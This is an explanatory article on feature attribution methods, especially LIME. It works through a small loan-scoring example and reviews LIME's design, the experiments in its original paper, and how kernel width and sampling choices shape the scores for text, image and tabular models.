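# Feature attribution methods such as LIME, and how they are tested on text, image and tabular models

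## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

A feature attribution is a list of scores that divides the credit for a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input, called features. In a table, a feature is usually a column; in a text, a token (a word or a fragment of one); and in an image, a pixel or a superpixel (a contiguous patch of similar pixels). A positive score means that the feature raised the prediction, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Methods that produce attributions are called explainers, and well-known ones include LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one near a single input, and a group of methods built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

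Consumer lending is a typical use of feature attribution. When a bank refuses a loan because a model gave the application a low score, US law requires the bank to tell the applicant why. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on lending rules, requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored". The bank may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, but it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A ranked list of feature scores is close to what such a notice needs, if the scores are right. Developers also use these lists to check whether a model relies on something it should not.

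Attributions of this kind are local because they concern one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the difference with the sentence "This is not bad". For one neural network that classified the sentence as positive, the explainer gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produced the result. The positive weight on "bad" makes sense for this sentence, but would be absurd as a general statement about the word.

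An explainer is post hoc if it works on an already trained model, rather than one simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. It is model-agnostic if it only needs to submit inputs to the model and collect the outputs. A model-agnostic explainer can use features other than the model's own. For example, many text models compute with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, but an explainer can still score the words.

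### The running example

A small invented model makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. It has three on/off features: x1 is steady income, x2 is low debt and x3 is a long credit history. The approval score is

f = 0.1 + 0.5·x1·x2 + 0.3·x3

With three on/off features there are only eight possible inputs.

| x1 steady income | x2 low debt | x3 long credit history | f |
|---|---|---|---|
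| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The applicant has all three features and scores 0.9. The baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of all three, scores 0.1. The attribution divides the difference of 0.8 among the three features.

Many explainers aim for completeness, which means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. If the prediction is 0.9, the baseline prediction is 0.1, and three features have scores φ1, φ2 and φ3, completeness requires φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Such an attribution is additive and can be written as g = φ0 + φ1·z1 + φ2·z2 + φ3·z3, where φ0 is the baseline prediction and each z is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

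Completeness is a weak requirement because very different scores can satisfy it. Both (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0.8) do, although the second set gives income and debt no credit. Any additive attribution also has to simplify this model. Income alone and low debt alone each add nothing to the baseline, but together they add 0.5, so no three scores can be added to reproduce the whole table.

### Which feature matters most

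One natural test is to remove the applicant's features one at a time. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without steady income, to 0.4 without low debt, and to 0.6 without the credit history. Income and debt rank highest, with drops of 0.5 each, against 0.3 for credit history. The drops add up to 1.3, well over the available 0.8, because the 0.5 that income and debt contribute jointly is counted twice.

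Starting from the baseline and adding one feature at a time gives the opposite ranking. Income adds 0, low debt adds 0, and credit history adds 0.3. Averaging the two tests gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3, which puts credit history narrowly first and happens to satisfy completeness. All of these lists are calculated correctly from the same table. We can't say which feature matters most until we define what "absent" means and which inputs count as "near" the applicant.

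First, the attributions depend on what "absent" means. If the baseline is a person with a steady income and nothing else, that person also scores 0.1, so the amount to divide is still 0.8. But income is now the same in the baseline and the input, so it gets 0, and low debt gets the full 0.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a simpler example, the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0), but the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 when it is (1, 0). They regard both answers as valid, for different comparisons.

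The choice of comparison has practical consequences for a refused applicant. Someone with steady income and a long history but high debt scores 0.4. Compared with the applicant who has everything, she is 0.5 short, all of it because of debt. Compared with the empty baseline, she is 0.3 ahead, and the attribution contains no reason for a refusal. The CFPB commentary says a lender may measure the applicant's shortfall on each factor against applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or against all applicants. A lender that uses applicants near the pass mark must still choose which ones. The credit-scoring study *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each declined applicant with 50 people who nearly or just passed (30 in one data set), and selects them in two ways. One selection represents that group broadly, so the attribution shows how the applicant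 differs from people near the pass mark in general. The other favours people whom the model's decision trees sort in much the same way as the applicant, so the attribution shows how she differs from similar people near the pass mark.

Some explainers fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input, and their results depend on which inputs count as "near". If the neighbourhood contains just the applicant and the three inputs that differ from hers in one feature, a linear formula fits all four points exactly, with slopes of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. At the baseline, that formula gives −0.4, where the model gives 0.1. If the neighbourhood is the whole table with equal weights, the best-fitting slopes are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3, so the third feature now has the largest slope instead of the smallest. This formula gives 0.775 for the applicant, where the model gives 0.9.

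How features are defined also affects the result. If we merge income and debt into a single feature called "finances", it gets 0.5 and overtakes credit history. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports the same kind of shift on census income data with SHAP, the most widely used implementation of Shapley values. Replacing a person's exact age with an age range changed how important age appeared. In the loan model, the merged score equals the sum of the two separate scores. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, this is not always true of Shapley values, so a lender cannot always add up column scores to get a group's score.

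### Five choices behind an additive attribution

Sarpong and Commey survey 105 works on attribution and trace the differences between explainers to five choices:

- Value function: what the model's output counts as when only some of the features are present.
- Reference: the input, or group of inputs, against which the explainer compares the prediction. This is the baseline.
- Path: the route from the baseline to the input, for explainers that change the features gradually.
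- Perturbation distribution: which altered inputs the explainer tries, and how often, which settles what "near" means.
- Conservation rule: which quantity keeps the same total from layer to layer, for explainers that pass the prediction backwards through a neural network.

No explainer needs all five. LIME depends mainly on the perturbation distribution, and Shapley methods on the value function and the reference.

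The value function is the least obvious of the five and, for Shapley methods, often the most consequential. Suppose steady income and low debt always occur together in the lender's records, and we want the score when only income is present. One value function fills in the baseline value for debt and gives 0.1. Another fills in low debt, because that normally accompanies a steady income, and gives 0.6 (leaving credit history at 0). The two agree only if the features are independent of one another. The first also queries the model about a person with steady income and high debt, but the records contain no such person. This is an off-distribution input, an altered input unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model's output there may mean very little.

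The path can matter just as much. If income and debt rise together from 0 to 1, each gets a score of 0.25. If income rises first, it gets a score of 0 because debt is still at 0, and debt then gets the full 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that researchers who report scores should also report the choices behind them. Their argument is mathematical, so better data or a larger model would not remove the problem.

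### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Once the choices are fixed, an attribution can still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Earlier work often treated the two as the same. The danger is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

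If the loan data had a fourth column, savings, that the formula did not use, an attribution that gave savings a score of 0.2 would be unfaithful. It would still be plausible, because a loan officer would find savings a sensible reason for approval. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with the explanations that language models write of their own choices, calls this error spurious attribution. The reverse error is critical omission, in which the explanation leaves out a feature that affected the decision. A list of reasons for the loan decision that left out low debt would be an example.

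An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests altogether, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

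Improving a model's behaviour also does not necessarily make its attributions more plausible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) trained image classifiers with objectives meant to discourage shortcuts, such as relying on a background that happens to appear with one class. It measured plausibility by how much of the attribution fell on the foreground object. The objectives that most improved the classifiers' behaviour were not necessarily the ones that scored highest on plausibility.

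Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, such as deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem because the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. For example, the scores (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) imply 0.35 for a person with steady income and nothing else, but the model gives 0.1. They think the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

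The CFPB raised the same concern in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), warning lenders that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that they must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, but the commentary requiring lenders to give accurate reasons remains.

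Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same when somebody reruns the explainer or changes the input slightly. It is easy to achieve and of little use by itself, because an explainer that gave every applicant identical scores would be perfectly stable. Some instability also comes from the model. Losing steady income lowers the model's output by 0.5 for the applicant with all three features but has no effect for an otherwise identical applicant with high debt, so a faithful attribution should differ between the two. Variation between reruns on the same input comes from the explainer, since neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

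### Attribution and causal effect

A feature's score can differ from the effect of changing the feature. In the running example, income may have a score of 0.25, but removing it lowers the applicant's prediction by 0.5, because the score is only her income's share of a joint result. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat the two as the same, claiming for example that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score.

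*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes dividing up one individual's prediction from estimating how a change would affect a population on average. If one applicant in five has low debt, giving everyone a steady income instead of none raises the average score by 0.1, but it raises this applicant's score by 0.5.

Both of those figures describe the model's output. The formula can't show whether steady income makes borrowers repay their loans. Real changes also rarely affect only one column. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt and closes her oldest account may improve x2 but worsen x3.

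The two readings can differ widely, as US mortgage data show. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained a model to predict loan denials from race, financial variables such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and other features. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal analysis of the same data estimated a direct effect of race of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of a further 6.1 points, in which race affects a person's finances and the finances affect the decision. SHAP attributed the indirect effect to the financial variables because they were inputs to the model. The causal estimates depend on assumptions about which variables influence which, and the paper presents the 1.9 points as a conservative lower bound. If the estimates are roughly right, a lender who took 0.8 points as the whole effect of race on denials would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

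## How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by approximating the model near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. This formula is called the surrogate, and its coefficients are the feature scores.

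A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one input. LIME therefore aims only for local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate should match the model near that input but may be badly wrong elsewhere.

### From an input to a list of scores

LIME first converts the input into an interpretable representation, a vector of ones and zeros that shows which human-readable parts are present. The vector has one entry per distinct word for a text and one per superpixel for an image. The original input is represented by a vector of all ones.

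LIME then makes samples by changing some of the ones to zeros. The 2016 algorithm randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones. Each vector corresponds to an altered input that the model can process, such as the same review with a few words missing. LIME fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for these altered inputs. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, so each class has its own explanation.

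The explanation is the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and πx is a rule that gives each sample a weight according to how close it is to x. L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted samples. Ω measures how complex g is. The loss in the paper is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

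In this formula z′ is a sample's vector of ones and zeros, z is the altered input that goes with it, and the sum runs over all samples. An error on a nearby sample costs more than an equal error on a distant one, because the weights follow an exponential kernel:

πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the input has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

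Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit for Ω. The complexity is 0 if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so an explanation never lists more than K words or superpixels. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, since there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100, so they use a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When the penalty is very strong, all the coefficients are zero, and as it weakens, features enter the formula one after another. K-Lasso takes K features from this sequence and then refits their coefficients by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

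The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about 10 minutes.

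The paper describes two limits of this design. First, the on/off parts may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. Users can check for this second problem by measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples. The authors' software returns this as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

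The software also differs from the paper in ways that affect the scores. According to the LIME package's documentation, Lasso is only an option. By default, the package adds features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all of them and keeps those with the highest weights. It fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found the penalty too small to matter at the usual sample sizes. The kernel also has a different scale. In Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's code for tables, the weight is exp(−D²/(2·width²)), so a width of 1 corresponds to σ = 1.41 in the paper. The package's code last changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, a record of the repository as of May 2025.

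### LIME on the running example

The loan model is small enough to work out LIME's scores by hand. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether each of the applicant's three features stays, and that the software's kernel weights the samples. The squared distance between a sample and the applicant is the number of features removed, so the weight is

exp(−(number of features removed)/(2·width²))

Let w = exp(−1/(2·width²)). Each removed feature multiplies a sample's weight by w, so a sample with one feature missing has weight w, and a sample with all three missing has weight w³. The coin makes a feature present and absent equally often, but its presence counts 1 and its absence counts w. The weighted share of samples in which a given feature is present is therefore

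p = 1/(1 + w)

This share is the same for every feature, and the features remain independent after weighting. Each feature's least-squares coefficient is therefore the weighted average output when the feature is present minus the weighted average when it is absent.

Without steady income, the term 0.5·x1·x2 is always 0. With steady income, it adds 0.5 whenever low debt is also present, which happens in a share p of the weighted samples. Income's score is therefore 0.5p, and by symmetry so is low debt's. Credit history adds 0.3 regardless of the other two, so its score is 0.3 at any width.

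The ranking changes where 0.5p = 0.3, so p = 0.6 and w = 2/3. Solving exp(−1/(2·width²)) = 2/3 gives a width of √(1/(2·ln 1.5)), or about 1.11. Income and debt rank first below that width, and credit history ranks first above it.

| Kernel width | p | Income and debt, each | Credit history | Surrogate's output for the applicant | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
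| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The scores are near (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) at very small widths and (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) at very large ones, matching the two neighbourhoods in the previous section. They add up to 0.8 only when the width is very large, and to 0.87 at the default width, so LIME does not generally satisfy completeness.

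The default width for three columns is 0.75·√3, or about 1.30, at which credit history ranks first by about 0.01. This small margin matters because K limits how many features LIME returns. If the lender asks for one reason, LIME returns credit history at the default width but income or debt at a width of 1. If the lender asks for two reasons at the default width, LIME returns credit history and either income or debt. Income and debt are tied, so chance differences between the samples determine which one is left out, although the applicant needed both.

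### Text, images and tables

The package has separate versions for text, images and tables. All three use the same weighted fit, but differ in what counts as a feature, what replaces it and how they draw samples.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A distinct word | A superpixel | A column's value lying in a certain range |
| When absent | The word is missing everywhere | The superpixel has one flat colour | The value lies in another range |
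| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Default kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75·√(number of columns) |
| Default number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

For text, the software chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses the words at random. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten are deleted together and share one score. This suits a model that only counts words. For a model that uses word order, the documentation recommends a setting that scores each position separately and replaces the deleted word with a placeholder. Deletion can also change a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" leaves "This is bad", and deleting "is" leaves "This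 not bad".

The weight of a text sample depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. A sample that has lost 10% of them has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost 90% has 0.02. (The package gives the default width as 25 because it multiplies the distances by 100.)

The image version first uses the quickshift algorithm to group nearby pixels of similar colour into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked with about 100 superpixels per image. Each superpixel has a 50% chance of being kept in a sample. The software fills the others with their own average colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. The weights follow the same formula as for text, but the samples are different. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of samples keep between 40 and 60, so the model almost never receives an image with only a few missing.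 By default, the software then highlights the five superpixels with the highest positive scores.

Filling a patch with its average colour barely changes the image if the patch is already nearly uniform, like clear sky. Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a superpixel could score near zero even if the model depends on it. They also tested LIME on an artificial detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape covered n superpixels, each scored about (1/2)^(n−1). Two superpixels get about 0.5 each and four get about 0.125 each, so the total credit shrinks as the shape spreads over more superpixels. Income and debt each get 0.25 at a very large width by the same rule, since their joint effect is 0.5 instead of 1.

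Tables need an extra step because a number such as an income can't simply be present or absent. The software divides each column into four ranges, called quartile bins, each holding about a quarter of the training data. Each on/off feature records whether a value falls in the same bin as the input's value, so the explanation lists conditions such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000", each with a score. To make a sample, the software draws a bin for every column and then a value inside that bin.

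For tabular data, LIME draws each column independently. Garreau and von Luxburg stress that the samples lose all correlations between columns. These samples can therefore include off-distribution inputs, such as high earners with small mortgages when the data contain none.

The samples are also less local than the method's name suggests. A new value has only about a one in four chance of landing in the input's own bin, so a typical sample from a ten-column table differs from the input in seven or eight columns. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, describe the result as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, though they add that the weighting offsets this. At the default width, the offset is modest. A sample with every column changed still has a weight of exp(−1/(2·0.75²)), or 0.41, however many columns there are. In the text and image versions, a sample with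 every feature removed has a weight of about 0.0003. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width for tables as √(0.75·columns). In the running example that would be 1.5 instead of 1.30, and credit history would still rank first.)

Columns with only a few possible values need no bins, and the software draws each value as often as it occurs in the training data. In the loan model, the chances of drawing a steady income and low debt are then no longer fixed at one half. If half the applicants in the data have a steady income but only one in five has low debt, then at the default width low debt keeps its score of 0.29 but income falls to 0.13, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged. Income's score falls because income only counts when debt is low, and samples with low debt are now rare.

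The loan formula also gives different results under the three versions. Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 stand for three words, three superpixels or three evenly split columns, and that the software uses its default widths and many samples. The scores come out as follows:

- Text: 0.29, 0.29 and 0.21
- Images: 0.38, 0.38 and 0.30
- Tables: 0.29, 0.29 and 0.30

The third word scores less than 0.30 because the text version always deletes at least one word. Apart from the unaltered input, the first two words appear together only in samples where the third is missing, so the surrogate partly attributes their joint effect to the third word's absence. A three-word text is an extreme case, since in a long text most pairs of words appear together in many samples.

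Other explainers reuse parts of LIME's design. KernelSHAP, for example, also fits a weighted regression, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

### Choosing which explanations to show

A single explanation reveals little about the model as a whole, and reading thousands of them is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the model's most important features.

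The procedure first explains every candidate input. It then gives each feature an overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all explanations, so that a word that matters in many documents ranks above one that matters in a few. Next, it repeatedly picks the explanation whose features add the most importance not yet covered, until it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read. It therefore passes over a document whose important words have all appeared already.

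This step-by-step choice always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage because coverage is submodular, meaning an explanation never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in their companion paper that it was unclear how to extend the approach to images and tables. Superpixel 12 in one photograph is unrelated to superpixel 12 in another, and every row of a table has a value in every column.

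### Experiments with simulated users

The 2016 paper tested LIME on models that classified 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. It compared LIME with three alternatives. The first, called parzen, approximates the whole model with a smooth function and uses that function's gradient at the input. The second, a greedy method, removes the most influential words one after another until the prediction changes. The third picks words at random. Every explanation contained at most ten words.

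To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words the model had used. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. The greedy method did about as well as parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

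This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a simple model uses. But the measure is recall, which counts how many of the right words appear in the list, regardless of their order, the size of their scores or any wrong words listed with them. If a model used three words, a list of those three and seven irrelevant ones would have perfect recall. In the running example, LIME would have perfect recall at every kernel width in the table above, even though the top feature changes.

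Another experiment tested whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user then made the same judgement from the explanation alone. LIME had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, for all the models on both data sets. However, the comparison with the greedy and random methods was uneven because the simulated user followed different rules. With LIME and parzen, the user rejected a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy words changed the surrogate's prediction. With the greedy and random methods, the user rejected it if the explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. Ten random words include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time, so the user was bound to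 reject nearly every prediction with the random method.

For the last simulation, the researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could learn to rely on it. In the test data, it appeared equally often in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was almost identical on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data. The simulated user read some explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy and chose the forest that depended on them less. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest most often, and its lead over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was largest when the user read only a few explanations. The simulated user recognised every artificial word it saw, so real users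 would do worse if they missed some misleading words.

### Experiments with people

The experiments with crowd workers used a classifier that sorted posts from a well-known newsgroup collection into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

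To test the classifier on other data, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed many of the misleading features by hand and trained a second classifier, which scored 69.0% on the web pages. Its accuracy on the newsgroup posts was 88.6%, lower than the first classifier's, so anyone choosing between the two by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

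Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw six posts with side-by-side explanations of both classifiers, each explanation limited to six words. They had to say which classifier would work better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or the greedy method, and the posts were chosen by submodular pick or at random, with 100 workers for each combination. Workers did well in all four groups, and best with LIME and submodular pick. The experiment shows that LIME helped more than the greedy method. But no group saw the posts without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped compared with reading only the posts and the two classifiers' predictions.

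In a follow-up, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each read ten explanations of ten words each, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new workers then reviewed each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers had no training in machine learning and never saw those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words over each sequence of three rounds, compared with 157 with randomly chosen posts, and accuracy improved more.

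This is the paper's most practical result because it is based on the classifier's accuracy on new data, not on people's opinions of the explanations. The experiment also suited the method unusually well, because the classifier's faults were individual words, and anyone who knows a little about religion can see that "Posting" is irrelevant. A fault in how the model combines sensible words would be much harder to spot in a list of words.

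The paper's best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, one labelled a husky in snow "wolf", and one labelled a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures.

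| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations evidently pointed to the snow, and most students drew the right conclusion. But no control group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations in between, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look at the ten pictures, which included two telling mistakes. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. The shortcut was also a visible patch of background, which superpixels can display, and the researchers knew in advance that it was there.

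The only classifier in this test was a bad one, so the drop in trust can't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which Inception labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that this explanation enhances trust in the classifier because the mistake is a reasonable one. This judges the explanation by its plausibility and assumes that the network used the highlighted region, which they tested only on models with at most ten active words.

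## How LIME's settings shape its explanations

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different scores. As the number of samples grows, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the input and LIME's settings. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out these values for tabular data, Mardaoui and Garreau for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images. All three analyses leave out the step that limits an explanation to K features.

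In each case, the explanation is linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations, and formulas for simple models extend to larger models that sum or average them.

### What the scores settle on for tables

For a table, the formula can be rearranged as follows:

score of column j = (average output when column j is in the input's bin) − (average output when it is in another bin)

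Both averages are taken over LIME's altered inputs, weighted by the kernel. A column the model ignores scores 0, because moving it between bins changes neither average. If the loan data had the unused savings column from the first section, LIME would correctly give it 0, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine data with a model that ignored six columns.

The formula uses the input's bins but not its exact values, so inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model's predictions for them differ. If one bin covers incomes from 30,000 to 45,000, LIME treats incomes of 31,000 and 44,000 alike, but an applicant earning 46,000 may get quite different scores.

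If the model is linear and aj is its coefficient for column j, the formula becomes

score of column j = aj × (mean of the input's bin − average of the other bins' means)

The score is proportional to the coefficient, as one would hope, and the kernel width has no effect on it.

Decision trees cause more trouble, because LIME can give a score to a feature that could not change the output on its own. Suppose a tree outputs 1 for applicants with an income in the top quarter and debt in the bottom quarter, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with both income and debt in the top quarter gets 0, and changing her income alone would not alter that. At a very large kernel width, LIME still gives her income a score of 0.25, because a quarter of the samples with a top-quarter income also have bottom-quarter debt and get a 1, while samples with a lower income always get a 0. An applicant who meets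 both conditions gets the same 0.25 for income. Garreau and von Luxburg consider such scores an undesirable artefact, though they expect them to be less visible in tables with many columns. They suggest that a distance based on more than the on/off vector might reduce the problem.

### What the scores settle on for text

Mardaoui and Garreau studied models that represent a document by TF-IDF weights. A word's weight is high if the word is frequent in the document but rare in the whole collection, and the weights are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. For a linear model,

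score of word j ≈ 1.36 × aj × (TF-IDF weight of word j)

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a weight of 0.1 scores about 0.27, while a word with a coefficient of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 scores about 0.34. Each score is the coefficient times the weight, multiplied by about 1.36. This factor arises because the weights of the remaining words are rescaled upward when LIME deletes some words. It is roughly the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

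Mardaoui and Garreau derived this formula for an unlimited kernel width, but it closely matched the results of 100 runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words. These experiments are better evidence that the scores stabilize than the accompanying proof is, because the proof requires a number of samples that grows with exp(10/width²). That term is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width, while LIME uses 5,000 samples.

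They also tested a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words high scores and every other word a score near 0. For a long text and a very large width, their formulas give a score of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. "Food" scores highest because it is enough by itself to make the tree output 1.

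### What the scores settle on for images

For a linear model of an image, Garreau and Mardaoui found that

score of a superpixel = sum over its pixels of (coefficient × (pixel value − replacement value))

This is exactly how much the model's output falls when the software blanks out the superpixel, and again the kernel width has no effect.

The formula also implies another weakness of the default average-colour fill. Replacing each pixel in a superpixel with the average produces changes that add up to zero, so if the model gives all the pixels the same coefficient, the superpixel's score is 0, however large that coefficient is. For example, a superpixel of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a coefficient of 1, contributes 2.0 to the output. LIME gives it a score of 2.0 with a black fill but 0 with the average fill.

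Garreau and Mardaoui tested whether a linear approximation could predict LIME's results for deep networks, which aren't linear. They used integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original, and added up its scores within each superpixel. They compared the two methods' top five superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images, but only 0.35 for Inception on larger photographs, which corresponds to sharing two or three superpixels out of five. Random choice would give about 0.05. The approximation therefore predicts LIME's results well for simple, smooth models but only roughly for large networks.

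### Sampling noise

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change if the software draws different samples, the user chooses another kernel width, or the software divides the input into different parts. Taking more samples reduces only the variation caused by sampling.

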